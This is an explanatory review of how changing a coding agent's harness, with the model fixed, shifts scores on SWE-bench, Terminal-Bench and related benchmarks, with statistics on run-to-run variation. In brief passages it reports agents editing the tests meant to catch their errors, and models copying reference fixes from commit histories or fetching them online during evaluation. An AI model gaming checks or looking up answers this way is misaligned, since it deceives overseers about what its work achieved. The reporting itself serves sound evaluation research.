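# How coding agents improve when the harness changes and the model does not

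## What is a coding harness, and when has only the harness changed?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands, change code and check the result. The model writes out each next step, and the software, called the harness, does everything else. Some authors call the harness a "scaffold". Widely used harnesses include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and OpenCode (from Anomaly).

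A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model used in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 80 billion of them. After training, the weights don't change, however many bugs the model fixes. A model reads and writes tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word, and its context window is the most tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined. Nothing carries over from one call to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model has only the text the harness gives it. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model quite different text for the same task.

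### One bug fix, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in OpenAI's harness. The harness builds a prompt and calls the model. The model either requests a tool call, meaning an action such as running a command, or writes a final message. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

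Django, a Python framework for building websites, used to accept usernames that ended in a line break, because a pattern in its validation code ended with `$` instead of `\Z`. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces a benchmark task based on this bug. Suppose a developer writes a test that fails because of the bug and asks an agent to make it pass. The agent would probably run the test, read the file, edit it, and run the test again, the same order as in the session that Ben Sghaier and colleagues illustrate. The harness's builders had to decide beforehand how some part of each step would work.

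1. The harness builds the first prompt. To the developer's message it adds standing instructions, definitions of the tools, and notes on permissions and the working directory. How much to add is a choice, and harnesses differ widely. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this preamble at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare research harness whose only tool is the command line.
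2. The harness calls the model, which asks to run the failing test. Here the harness settings cover how long a reply may be and what happens when a reply hits that cap. Claude Code prompts the model to carry on. OpenCode does not, and the cut-off reply can end the run.
3. The harness extracts the command from the reply and runs it, usually in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do little damage. Its rules say which commands need the developer's permission, how long one may run, and whether a garbled request leads to an error message or a retry.
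4. The test fails and prints an error report, which the harness appends to the history. It may keep the whole report or shorten it. mini-SWE-agent keeps only the beginning and end of a very long output.
5. The model, now working from the full history, asks for the file that holds the username check. In mini-SWE-agent it has to compose shell commands to find and print the file, while OpenCode also offers dedicated search and read tools. A harness could instead look up likely files in advance and put them in the prompt.
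6. The model requests the edit, `\Z` for `$` in two places. The harness fixes the form an edit takes (replace one passage, or rewrite the file) and the feedback the model gets if the edit does not apply.
7. The model reruns the test, and it passes. On a longer job the history might by now be close to filling the context window, and the harness needs a rule for that. Codex swaps the history for a shorter substitute once the token count passes a threshold.
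8. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, which in Codex ends the turn. Another harness might first run the rest of the test suite and send the model back to work if something broke. Limits can also end a run early: Liu and Han allowed 300 steps per task, Ben Sghaier and colleagues 600 seconds.

The developer then reads the patch and merges it or sends it back. This review is stricter than the automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said they would not accept many of the ones that passed the tests.

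*Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes loops like the one above, in which the model chooses the order of steps, from fixed workflows, in which the harness moves the work through set stages and the model only produces the output of each stage.

### The parts of a harness

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, count twelve modules in a modern harness, including logging and permissions. Six parts matter most for what an agent can solve:

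- Instructions give the model its role, its rules and the form its answers should take.
- Tools are the actions that the model can request, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test.
- Context management keeps, shortens or drops earlier work so that the prompt fits the window, and retrieval brings in code or documents that the prompt lacks.
- Planning gives the model somewhere to write down a task list and update it.
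- Checking runs tests or reviews a change before the harness accepts the work as finished.
- Subagents are separate runs, each with a fresh history, that take on one piece of the job and send back a report.

How well checks work depends on whether the agent can edit them. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), one operator's account of running coding agents, reports that agents altered the tests meant to catch their errors and that the operator then write-protected those files.

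### How the benchmarks set and grade tasks

Most claims about harnesses rest on three benchmarks. All of them grade by running tests, with no person reading the code.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from popular open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The patch must pass every hidden test, including tests that failed before the original fix and tests that already passed. To assemble the set, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers on each task, and drop the unfair ones.

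*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of grading on larger tasks. It contains 1,865 tasks, 731 of them released, from 41 repositories. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. The agent receives the problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions it should write.

Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of command-line work. Its tasks include assembling proteins for synthesis and closing security holes, according to the catalogue of Harbor, the framework that runs it. Another task, published by the testing firm Vals AI, is to train a small language-processing model. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each of the 89 tasks in that version runs in its own container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and the agent is graded only on the state in which it leaves the container.

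The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, with one attempt per task unless otherwise stated. Papers also call it the resolve rate or pass@1. Solving one more task raises the pass rate by 0.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 1.1 on an 89-task Terminal-Bench, and 2 on the 50-task samples that some studies use to save money.

All three benchmarks have defects. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0,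 and repairing them raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points. The instructions for one task called for a query in one database language, but its tests checked for another (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

These defects probably do less harm to a comparison of harnesses than to a ranking of models. A test that rejects correct patches rejects them from both harnesses, and the model has memorised the same fixes whichever harness it runs in. The defects do reduce the number of tasks on which two harnesses could differ. The exception is a harness that gives the model access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions out of the projects' commit histories. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the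 published fix in 312 of 439 trials, and Liu and Han discarded those results.

### What counts as a harness-only change

A change is harness-only when the weights, the tasks, the grading and the computation allowed per task all stay the same. Examples include new instructions, different tools, a different retrieval method, new rules for trimming the history, or a required test run before the agent may stop. The amount of computation used can still differ within that limit. With the same DeepSeek model, Liu and Han's agents took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. The harness caused that difference, so a report of the results should include it alongside the pass rate.

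Reasoning effort is harder to classify. Many models accept a setting for how much they write before answering. Changing it doesn't change the weights, and the harness often sends the setting, so a harness update can raise the effort without the user noticing. But any harness that uses the same setting can get the gain from more effort. It is therefore better to treat effort as part of the computation allowance and hold it equal, as Liu and Han did by setting it to high in all three harnesses wherever the model's interface accepted the setting.

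Allowing several attempts per task raises a similar problem, and the wording of a claim can hide it. If a harness makes five attempts and picks one to submit, the weights are fixed but the computation has gone up about fivefold. This is test-time scaling, the subject of papers such as *SWE-Replay* (2026), and a fair comparison gives the old harness five attempts too. If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts passes, the result is not an ordinary pass rate, because a real user has no hidden tests to identify the successful attempt. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard's standard command also runs every task five times, but it averages the results to get a steadier score.

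Coding agents often use a second model to review the first one's work, and *Beyond the Agent Harness* lists this among its author's working lessons. If the reviewer is the same model with different instructions, only the harness has changed, though the system uses more compute. A different model adds new weights, and if it is stronger, it may be supplying the answers. The pair may well be a better product, but its results aren't evidence of what the first model could do alone.

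A vendor can replace the model behind a product name without telling anyone, and people comparing results before and after may then credit the harness with an improvement that came from the new model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ruled this out by running the model on their own server while they tested 35 releases of one harness. Hu and colleagues specify the original DeepSeek-R1 because a later release has nearly the same name. Extra training for a particular harness also changes the model's weights. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka gives the example of OpenAI keeping GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex as separate variants. Conversely, Ben Sghaier and colleagues observe that users who notice an agent has got worse after an update tend to blame the model, when the harness may be the only thing that changed.

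Five questions sort out most claims:

1. Are the weights the same, by dated release or by a copy the testers host themselves, and not just by product name?
2. Are the tasks and tests the same, in the same version?
3. Did both sides have the same reasoning effort, number of attempts, time limit and network access?
4. Did any other model take part on one side only?
5. Has anyone rerun the old setup, given that an unchanged agent rarely gets the same score twice?

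A "no" to either of the first two questions rules out a harness-only reading. After a "no" to the third or fourth, that reading may still be possible if the testers check how much the inequality mattered. Liu and Han, for example, gave OpenCode less time than Claude Code on one set of hard tasks. When they reran OpenCode with the longer limit, it passed 32 of 89 trials, up from 31, so the shorter limit had made little difference.

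The questions are most useful on figures that look clean. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. The two entries have the same date, model name and tasks, but the leaderboard has no column for reasoning effort. Time may also matter a great deal. On the same version, *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered scores by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. A slower harness is a drawback for someone who is waiting. But if Terminus 2 only needs more time, the five-point gap on the leaderboard may reflect the harnesses' speed more than which problems the model can solve in them.

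## How far have scores risen with the model held fixed?

Since 2024, people who kept a model and changed its harness have reported gains of 3 to 54 points. Some tested their own new harness against an older or simpler one. Others compared entries on a public leaderboard, where companies submit different harnesses running the same model. A few research groups ran several harnesses under common rules, which is the best way to learn how much harnesses differ. The largest gains mostly come from comparisons with harnesses that the model could barely operate or that could barely submit an answer.

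### SWE-agent, 2024

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that a command line built for people is a poor fit for a language model. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of commands designed for it, including a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. The model solved 12.47% of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench with these commands, compared with 1.31% under the earlier approach, in which a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a patch in one go.

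Much of that gap comes from letting the model work in a loop. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, the model solved 2.67% of tasks in one go, 11.0% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The loop therefore added about 8 points, and SWE-agent's special commands added another 7. Those commands raised the average cost of a solved task only from $1.46 to $1.67.

The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 points over the plain command line, but that figure compares SWE-agent, given a worked example in its prompt, to a command-line agent given none. The gain is 7.0 points if both get the example and 9.0 if neither does. More generally, whoever builds a new harness also sets up the old one for comparison, and has little reason to spend weeks improving the old one.

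Builders do know exactly what they changed, though, which a leaderboard's readers usually don't. Yang and colleagues also chose their design using a separate development set, so the tasks they reported on were held out, meaning they weren't used to design the harness. Other developers soon got similar results. When Anthropic described its harness for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it credited open-source developers and startups with greatly improving performance while using the same model. The table below includes two later results from builders that Zhang and colleagues list, one from the company LangChain and one from the developer Bölük.

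### Epoch AI's review of SWE-bench Verified, 2025

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) concluded that the harness determines the score as much as the model's raw capabilities do. People have often repeated this claim, but it is based on three pairs of scores in a footnote, none of which isolates the effect of changing the harness.

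In the first pair, Claude 3.7 rises from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. Anthropic got the higher score through test-time scaling. It generated many answers to each task, discarded those that failed the visible tests, and used a second model, trained to score answers, to choose among the rest. The two scores also seem to be based on different numbers of tasks. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of online notes on the models, gives Anthropic's figures as 63.7% and 70.3% on the same 489 tasks. Since 63.7% of 489 equals 62.3% of 500, the 62.3% score probably counts the 11 missing tasks as failures. On the same tasks, the gain is 6.6 points instead of 7.9, and the extra attempts probably account for much of it.

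GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, a fixed workflow that asks the model for several candidate patches and selects one. OpenAI reported the higher score, on all 500 tasks. The 10-point gain is real for users of Agentless, but some of it may come from the extra candidates.

DeepSeek R1-0528 had the widest gap, scoring 33% with Epoch AI's tools and, according to DeepSeek, 57.6% in Agentless. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often couldn't call the tools they were given, which caused runs to fail. Agentless needs no tool calls, so much of the 25-point difference is plausibly due to a model of that period failing to call tools correctly. If so, a harness that suits such a model makes a big difference, but a newer model would gain far less.

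In a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reported that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the effect is especially large for weaker models. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own harness and the models' scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The same update also changed the test environments and token limits, so the rise can't all be attributed to the harness.

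These figures make it plausible that two reasonable harnesses could score around 10 points apart with the same 2025 model. They don't establish that harness and model matter equally, which would require varying both over comparable ranges.

### One model in nine harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0

The best-known leaderboard comparison, in *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), covers nine Terminal-Bench entries that use Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code, made by the same company as the model, came last with 58.0%. Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, scored 62.9%, the median entry (Factory's Droid) 69.9%, and ForgeCode, in first place, 79.8%. The gap between first and last is 21.8 points, or about 19 of the 89 tasks. The leaderboard gives the top and bottom scores margins of error of less than 3 points each, so chance can't explain a gap that wide.

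ForgeCode's lead could still have causes besides better design. Gorinova and colleagues point out that two entries with the same model name may have run at different reasoning effort. The programming interface a harness uses to reach the model can also matter. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that one model's scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between two interfaces. Terminal-Bench's tasks are also public, so a company can tune its harness on the same tasks used to score it. Some of ForgeCode's lead may not carry over to a user's own work.

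Outsiders can check only some of the leaderboard results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compared the leaderboard with the public logs of submitted runs and found logs for only 55 of 142 visible entries, even with a loose matching rule. The survey treats the results as observational evidence, which seems right. It found large score differences between harnesses running the same model, and found that newer models generally score higher than older ones.

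The Opus 4.6 entries establish that the model could score nearly 80% on these tasks at a time when it scored 58% in its maker's own harness. They are useful evidence on whether a fixed model has unused capability, but much weaker evidence on which design choices brought it out.

Claude Code did better than a standard harness on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in Claude Code and 45.9% in SEAL, the harness that testers use for every model. Zhang and colleagues compare this 9.5-point difference with the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in SEAL, and infer that harnesses vary about twice as much as models. The comparison is uneven because leading models were bound to have similar scores, while the two harnesses were a plain standard one and a commercial product. Adding an older model to the six would have reversed the result.

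### Studies that vary both the harness and the model

An experimenter who runs every combination of model and harness can keep the tasks, time limit and grading the same. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard does this, and Zhang and colleagues quote its results on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, a harness intended for all kinds of tasks. GPT-5 at medium effort solved 46% and 12%. The sample is small, but the difference for each model is 17 tasks out of 50, which is still large. The most likely explanation is that a general harness can be very bad at coding, which doesn't help anyone choosing between two harnesses made for it.

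*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran six general-purpose harnesses with eight models on 106 tasks, one run per combination. Averaged over the models, OpenClaw scored lowest at 52.4 and NanoBot highest at 76.2, a spread of 23.8 points. The score, unlike a pass rate, multiplies how complete the work was by how well the agent went about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the second part, but most of the gap does not depend on that judgment, since the two harnesses are still 21.6 points apart on completion alone. A bigger limitation is that only 22 of the 106 tasks were software engineering. The rest covered work such as data analysis and office communication.

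*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for code alone. The researchers assembled 350 bug reports and feature requests from 43 projects in eight programming languages, and gave every harness the same prompt and an hour per task. With Qwen 3.6-flash as the model, scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses, nearly as much as the 29.4 points across nine models with OpenClaw as the harness.

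Those two numbers are nearly equal, but they don't establish that the harness matters as much as the model. One is the spread across nine models and the other across five harnesses. A larger group usually has a wider spread (about 1.3 times as wide here, if both groups come from the same bell curve), so the comparison understates the importance of the harnesses. But it also uses the larger of two harness results, which overstates their importance. Zheng and colleagues tested the five harnesses with two models, and the scores spanned 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but 12.5 with GLM 5.1. Someone using GLM 5.1 could reasonably conclude that the model matters more than the harness, but the Qwen 3.6-flash result doesn't clearly support that conclusion.

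#### The jump from 19.1% to 73.4%

Zheng and colleagues also report that OpenClaw, with GLM 5.1 throughout, solved 19.1% of the tasks with one way of connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with another. This 54-point gain, mentioned at the start, needs explaining.

SWE-bench's grading program accepts only a patch in a strict text format that lists the changed lines with their line numbers and surrounding lines. OpenClaw is a general assistant and doesn't produce such a patch, so connecting software, called an adapter, has to get one from it. The minimal adapter sent OpenClaw the bug report and asked the model to type out the patch in its final reply. Models are bad at this, and one wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make the patch impossible to apply. The task then counts as failed even if the idea behind the fix was right. The full adapter had the agent edit the files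 itself, and a program then produced the patch by comparing the files before and after. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

Most of the 54-point gain probably came from getting finished fixes to the grader. Harness quality also played a part, because the form in which a model makes its edits is a normal part of harness design, and the full adapter also gave the agent better instructions and a properly prepared workspace. Zheng and colleagues tested these changes only together and don't claim to know how much each contributed. But people who use OpenClaw for programming don't ask it to write out patches from memory, so the 54-point gain doesn't apply to ordinary use.

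Work on the adapter also revealed that some of the benchmark's containers still held the projects' later history, including the real fixes. In a test on the 300 tasks in languages other than Python, deleting that history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.0. An experimenter who runs all the harnesses can close such a leak for all of them at once. On a leaderboard, a model might find the fixes under one harness but not under another, which would distort the comparison.

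#### The results from later in 2026

Both studies have since appeared in enlarged versions. In the autumn, Zheng and colleagues reported on seven harnesses and three models, with three runs of each pair. The gap on Qwen 3.6-flash narrowed slightly to 24.3 points. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the newest and generally the strongest of the three models, it was 10.2 points, from 71.5% in GenericAgent to 81.7% in Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent came first with all three models, so some harnesses seem to be better whichever model they run. It cost three times as much to run as GenericAgent ($36 against $12 for the whole set), but spending doesn't fully explain the difference in scores, because OpenClaw cost $50 and solved fewer tasks than Hermes Agent.

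Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on 274 general tasks. Their closest measure to a pass rate is the share of tasks that earned full credit. Changing the harness around one model moved that share by between 4.0 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 16.1 points (Qwen3.8-27B), and by less than 8 points for half of the models. Changing the model inside one harness moved it by between 6.6 and 15.7 points. On this evidence, the choice of harness matters about as much as the choice of model. However, each combination was run only once, and the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would still differ by a few points by chance.

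The order of the harnesses changed between the two versions, so a ranking from one study is a poor guide to the next. In May, NanoBot led and OpenClaw came last, but in the later version OpenClaw has a higher average score than Nanobot (as the harness is now spelled) with nine of the ten models. The tasks, models and scoring were all new, and at least some of the software had been updated, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

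### The record in order of time

The table puts the main comparisons in order. "Before" means the lower-scoring harness where nobody actually replaced one with the other.

| Published | Model | Benchmark and tasks | Harness before → after | Score before → after | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench, 2,294 | File search and one-go patch → SWE-agent | 1.3% → 12.5% | Yang and colleagues, own harness |
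| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite, 300 | Command line only → SWE-agent | 11.0% → 18.0% | Yang and colleagues, own harness |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified, 500 | SWE-agent → Agentless | 23% → 33.2% | Paired by Brand and Denain; higher score from OpenAI |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, 489 | One attempt → many attempts, ranked | 63.7% → 70.3% | Anthropic; uses extra computation |
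| 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified, about 500 | Epoch AI's tools → Agentless | 33% → 57.6% | Epoch AI, then DeepSeek |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini, 50 | HAL Generalist → SWE-agent | 34% → 68% | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | SEAL → Claude Code | 45.9% → 55.4% | Leaderboard figures quoted by Zhang and colleagues |
| 2026 | One fixed model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 | LangChain's harness → same with new prompt, added software layers and checks | 52.8% → 66.5% | LangChain, own harness |
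| 2026 | One fixed model | Coding tasks | Existing edit tool → Bölük's | About tenfold | Bölük, own harness |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 | Claude Code → ForgeCode | 58.0% → 79.8% | Separate leaderboard entries, collected by Gorinova and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Average of eight | Harness-Bench, 106 | OpenClaw → NanoBot | 52.4 → 76.2 (composite) | Yao and colleagues |
| June 2026 | GLM 5.1 | Claw-SWE-Bench, 350 | OpenClaw, minimal adapter → full adapter | 19.1% → 73.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
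| June 2026 | Qwen 3.6-flash | Claw-SWE-Bench, 350 | Worst → best of five | 27.4 points apart | Zheng and colleagues |
| Autumn 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench, 350 | GenericAgent → Hermes Agent | 71.5% → 81.7% | Zheng and colleagues, three runs each |
| Autumn 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench, 350 | GenericAgent → same, rewritten by the search program Meta-Harness | 71.5% → 74.9% | Zheng and colleagues; tuned on the test tasks |
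| Later in 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Harness-Bench, 274 | Nanobot → OpenCode | 17.2% → 33.2% (full credit) | Yao and colleagues, one run each |

Without the rows where the model could hardly use the harness or the fix didn't reach the grader, most gains fall between about 7 and 25 points. A developer who moves from one decent harness to another will probably gain less, because people publish before-and-after results when the "after" is good, and a spread between best and worst compares only the two extremes.

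### Which models gain most

Epoch AI's remark that weaker models depend more on the harness fits the Claw-SWE-Bench results, where the gap between harnesses on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is less than half the gap on Qwen 3.6-flash. But general weakness can't be the whole explanation. Gemma-4-31B is among the lowest scorers in the later version of Harness-Bench, yet changing its harness moved its full-credit share by only 5.1 points. How well the model suits the harness seems to matter more. Qwen3.8-27B did badly in a harness called Goose, partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used the command line. Yao and colleagues found calls to missing tools on 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so these calls explain only part of the shortfall.

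Scores also bunch together near the top of a benchmark. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, and two other models had passed 96%. A better harness could raise Claude Opus 5's score by at most 3 points, or 15 tasks, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved only 11% of tasks from the same collection in an agent with only a command line. Models may have memorised some of the fixes since, but special commands can now add almost nothing on these tasks, however much they once helped.

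Harnesses are also hard to compare when scores are very low. SlopCodeBench tests agents on a series of changes to the same program. On the first score listed in its leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, Kimi K2.5 gets 4.59 in both Kimi CLI and OpenCode and 3.57 in Claude Code. MiniMax M2.7 appears twice in the same version of Claude Code, at 2.55 and 2.04, and once in OpenCode, at 1.53. The two Claude Code entries differ by 0.51, the same as the gap between the lower one and OpenCode, so at this level we can't distinguish a small real difference between harnesses from chance.

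## How much of the difference survives repeated, controlled runs?

Most published comparisons run each combination of model and harness once. In 2026, several researchers repeated their runs or estimated how much scores could vary by chance. When every harness worked properly, they usually couldn't distinguish the pass rates. A few pairings of model and harness did differ, by 8 to 14 points in the best-measured coding cases, and the better harness for one model was sometimes the worse one for another. Costs often differed far more than pass rates.

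### Why one run is not enough

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so an agent can take different routes through the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of token is). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of a combination's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

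Reruns can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always take the most likely token, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests produce small differences that grow. In two such runs on a Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then planned to "search" for a class in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

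The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so about one pair in twenty will differ by more than 4 points by chance. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation of a single run would be about √10 times as large, or 4.7 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. With a standard deviation of σ and a true difference of δ, each agent needs about

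n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

runs, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At σ = 1.5, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. For a 10-point difference, one run each is enough.

Some harness differences in the same data are far too large to be chance. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. With five attempts per task at temperature zero, it solved about 60% in R2E-Gym, close to its one-attempt score in nano-agent. The model could evidently solve most of these tasks in either harness but was much less reliable in R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, by about 6 points at temperature zero.

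On a single task, results vary even more between reruns relative to the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program, so extra attempts can be worth paying for even when they are too few to rank the agents.

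### Reruns as the yardstick

If switching harnesses changes the results no more than rerunning the old harness does, there is no reason to credit the new one. Liu and Han built their study around this problem. They ran each of seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, in unmodified versions of Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five models in all three.

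The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set contained the 45 hardest tasks, which the benchmark's annotators expected to take a person over an hour, and the other contained 447 of the remaining tasks. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the larger one.

Liu and Han first relied on the prompt to keep the agents offline, then blocked all network access except to the model. They blocked it because DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of the early trials with web access. Of the trials that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the leak's effect exactly. But a harness with better web tools could have scored higher simply by finding more answers. The leak would also have distorted comparisons between models, because the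 Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials.

OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails when internet access is blocked. Without that program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the researchers installed the program in advance.

The table gives the number of hard tasks passed in each run, out of 45 unless it says otherwise.

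| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 of 44 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness led in every run. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, and all three harnesses passed 24 in the second. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek's own harness once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It passed 21 tasks, within the range of the other three.

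Two runs can have the same total and still solve different tasks, so the researchers also counted the tasks whose outcome changed. On the hard set, the median rerun changed 13% of outcomes, or six tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. The 26% figure depends on which models are in the study, and seven models of similar strength would probably have given a lower one. In the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 37 tasks and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B about 11, so their outcomes had to differ on at least 26 tasks.

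If the harnesses had different strengths, a task that only one of them solved should tend to be solved by only that harness in the next run. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven. The agents also edited much the same files whichever harness they ran in. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the similarity was 0.80 between runs in the same harness, 0.79 between runs in different harnesses, and 0.74 between runs with different models.

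The larger set allows a tighter estimate. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 in Claude Code's, even though Claude Code has far more tools and sends about twenty times as much standing text with each call. An average can hide gains on some models and losses on others, and the estimates for single models ranged from Claude Code being 1.8 points behind to 2.0 ahead. Of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses on one model, eight were precise enough to exclude a difference of more than 5 points.

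Reruns also prevented a false finding. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the gap was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. When both runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### How small a difference can a task set reveal?

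When two harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help tell them apart. Suppose two runs on 45 tasks disagree on six, the typical number in Liu and Han's data. If the harnesses are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that passed in each disagreement.

Suppose two harnesses get different results on six of 45 tasks. If all six favour the same harness, its lead is 6 ÷ 45, or 13 points. If the harnesses were equally good, this would happen with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 2/64, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.031, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If five favour one harness and one favours the other, the lead is still 9 points, but the p-value rises to 2 × (6 + 1)/64, or 0.22. Equally good harnesses would therefore produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. With only five disagreements, the p-value is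 0.063 even if all five favour the same harness, which is above the threshold.

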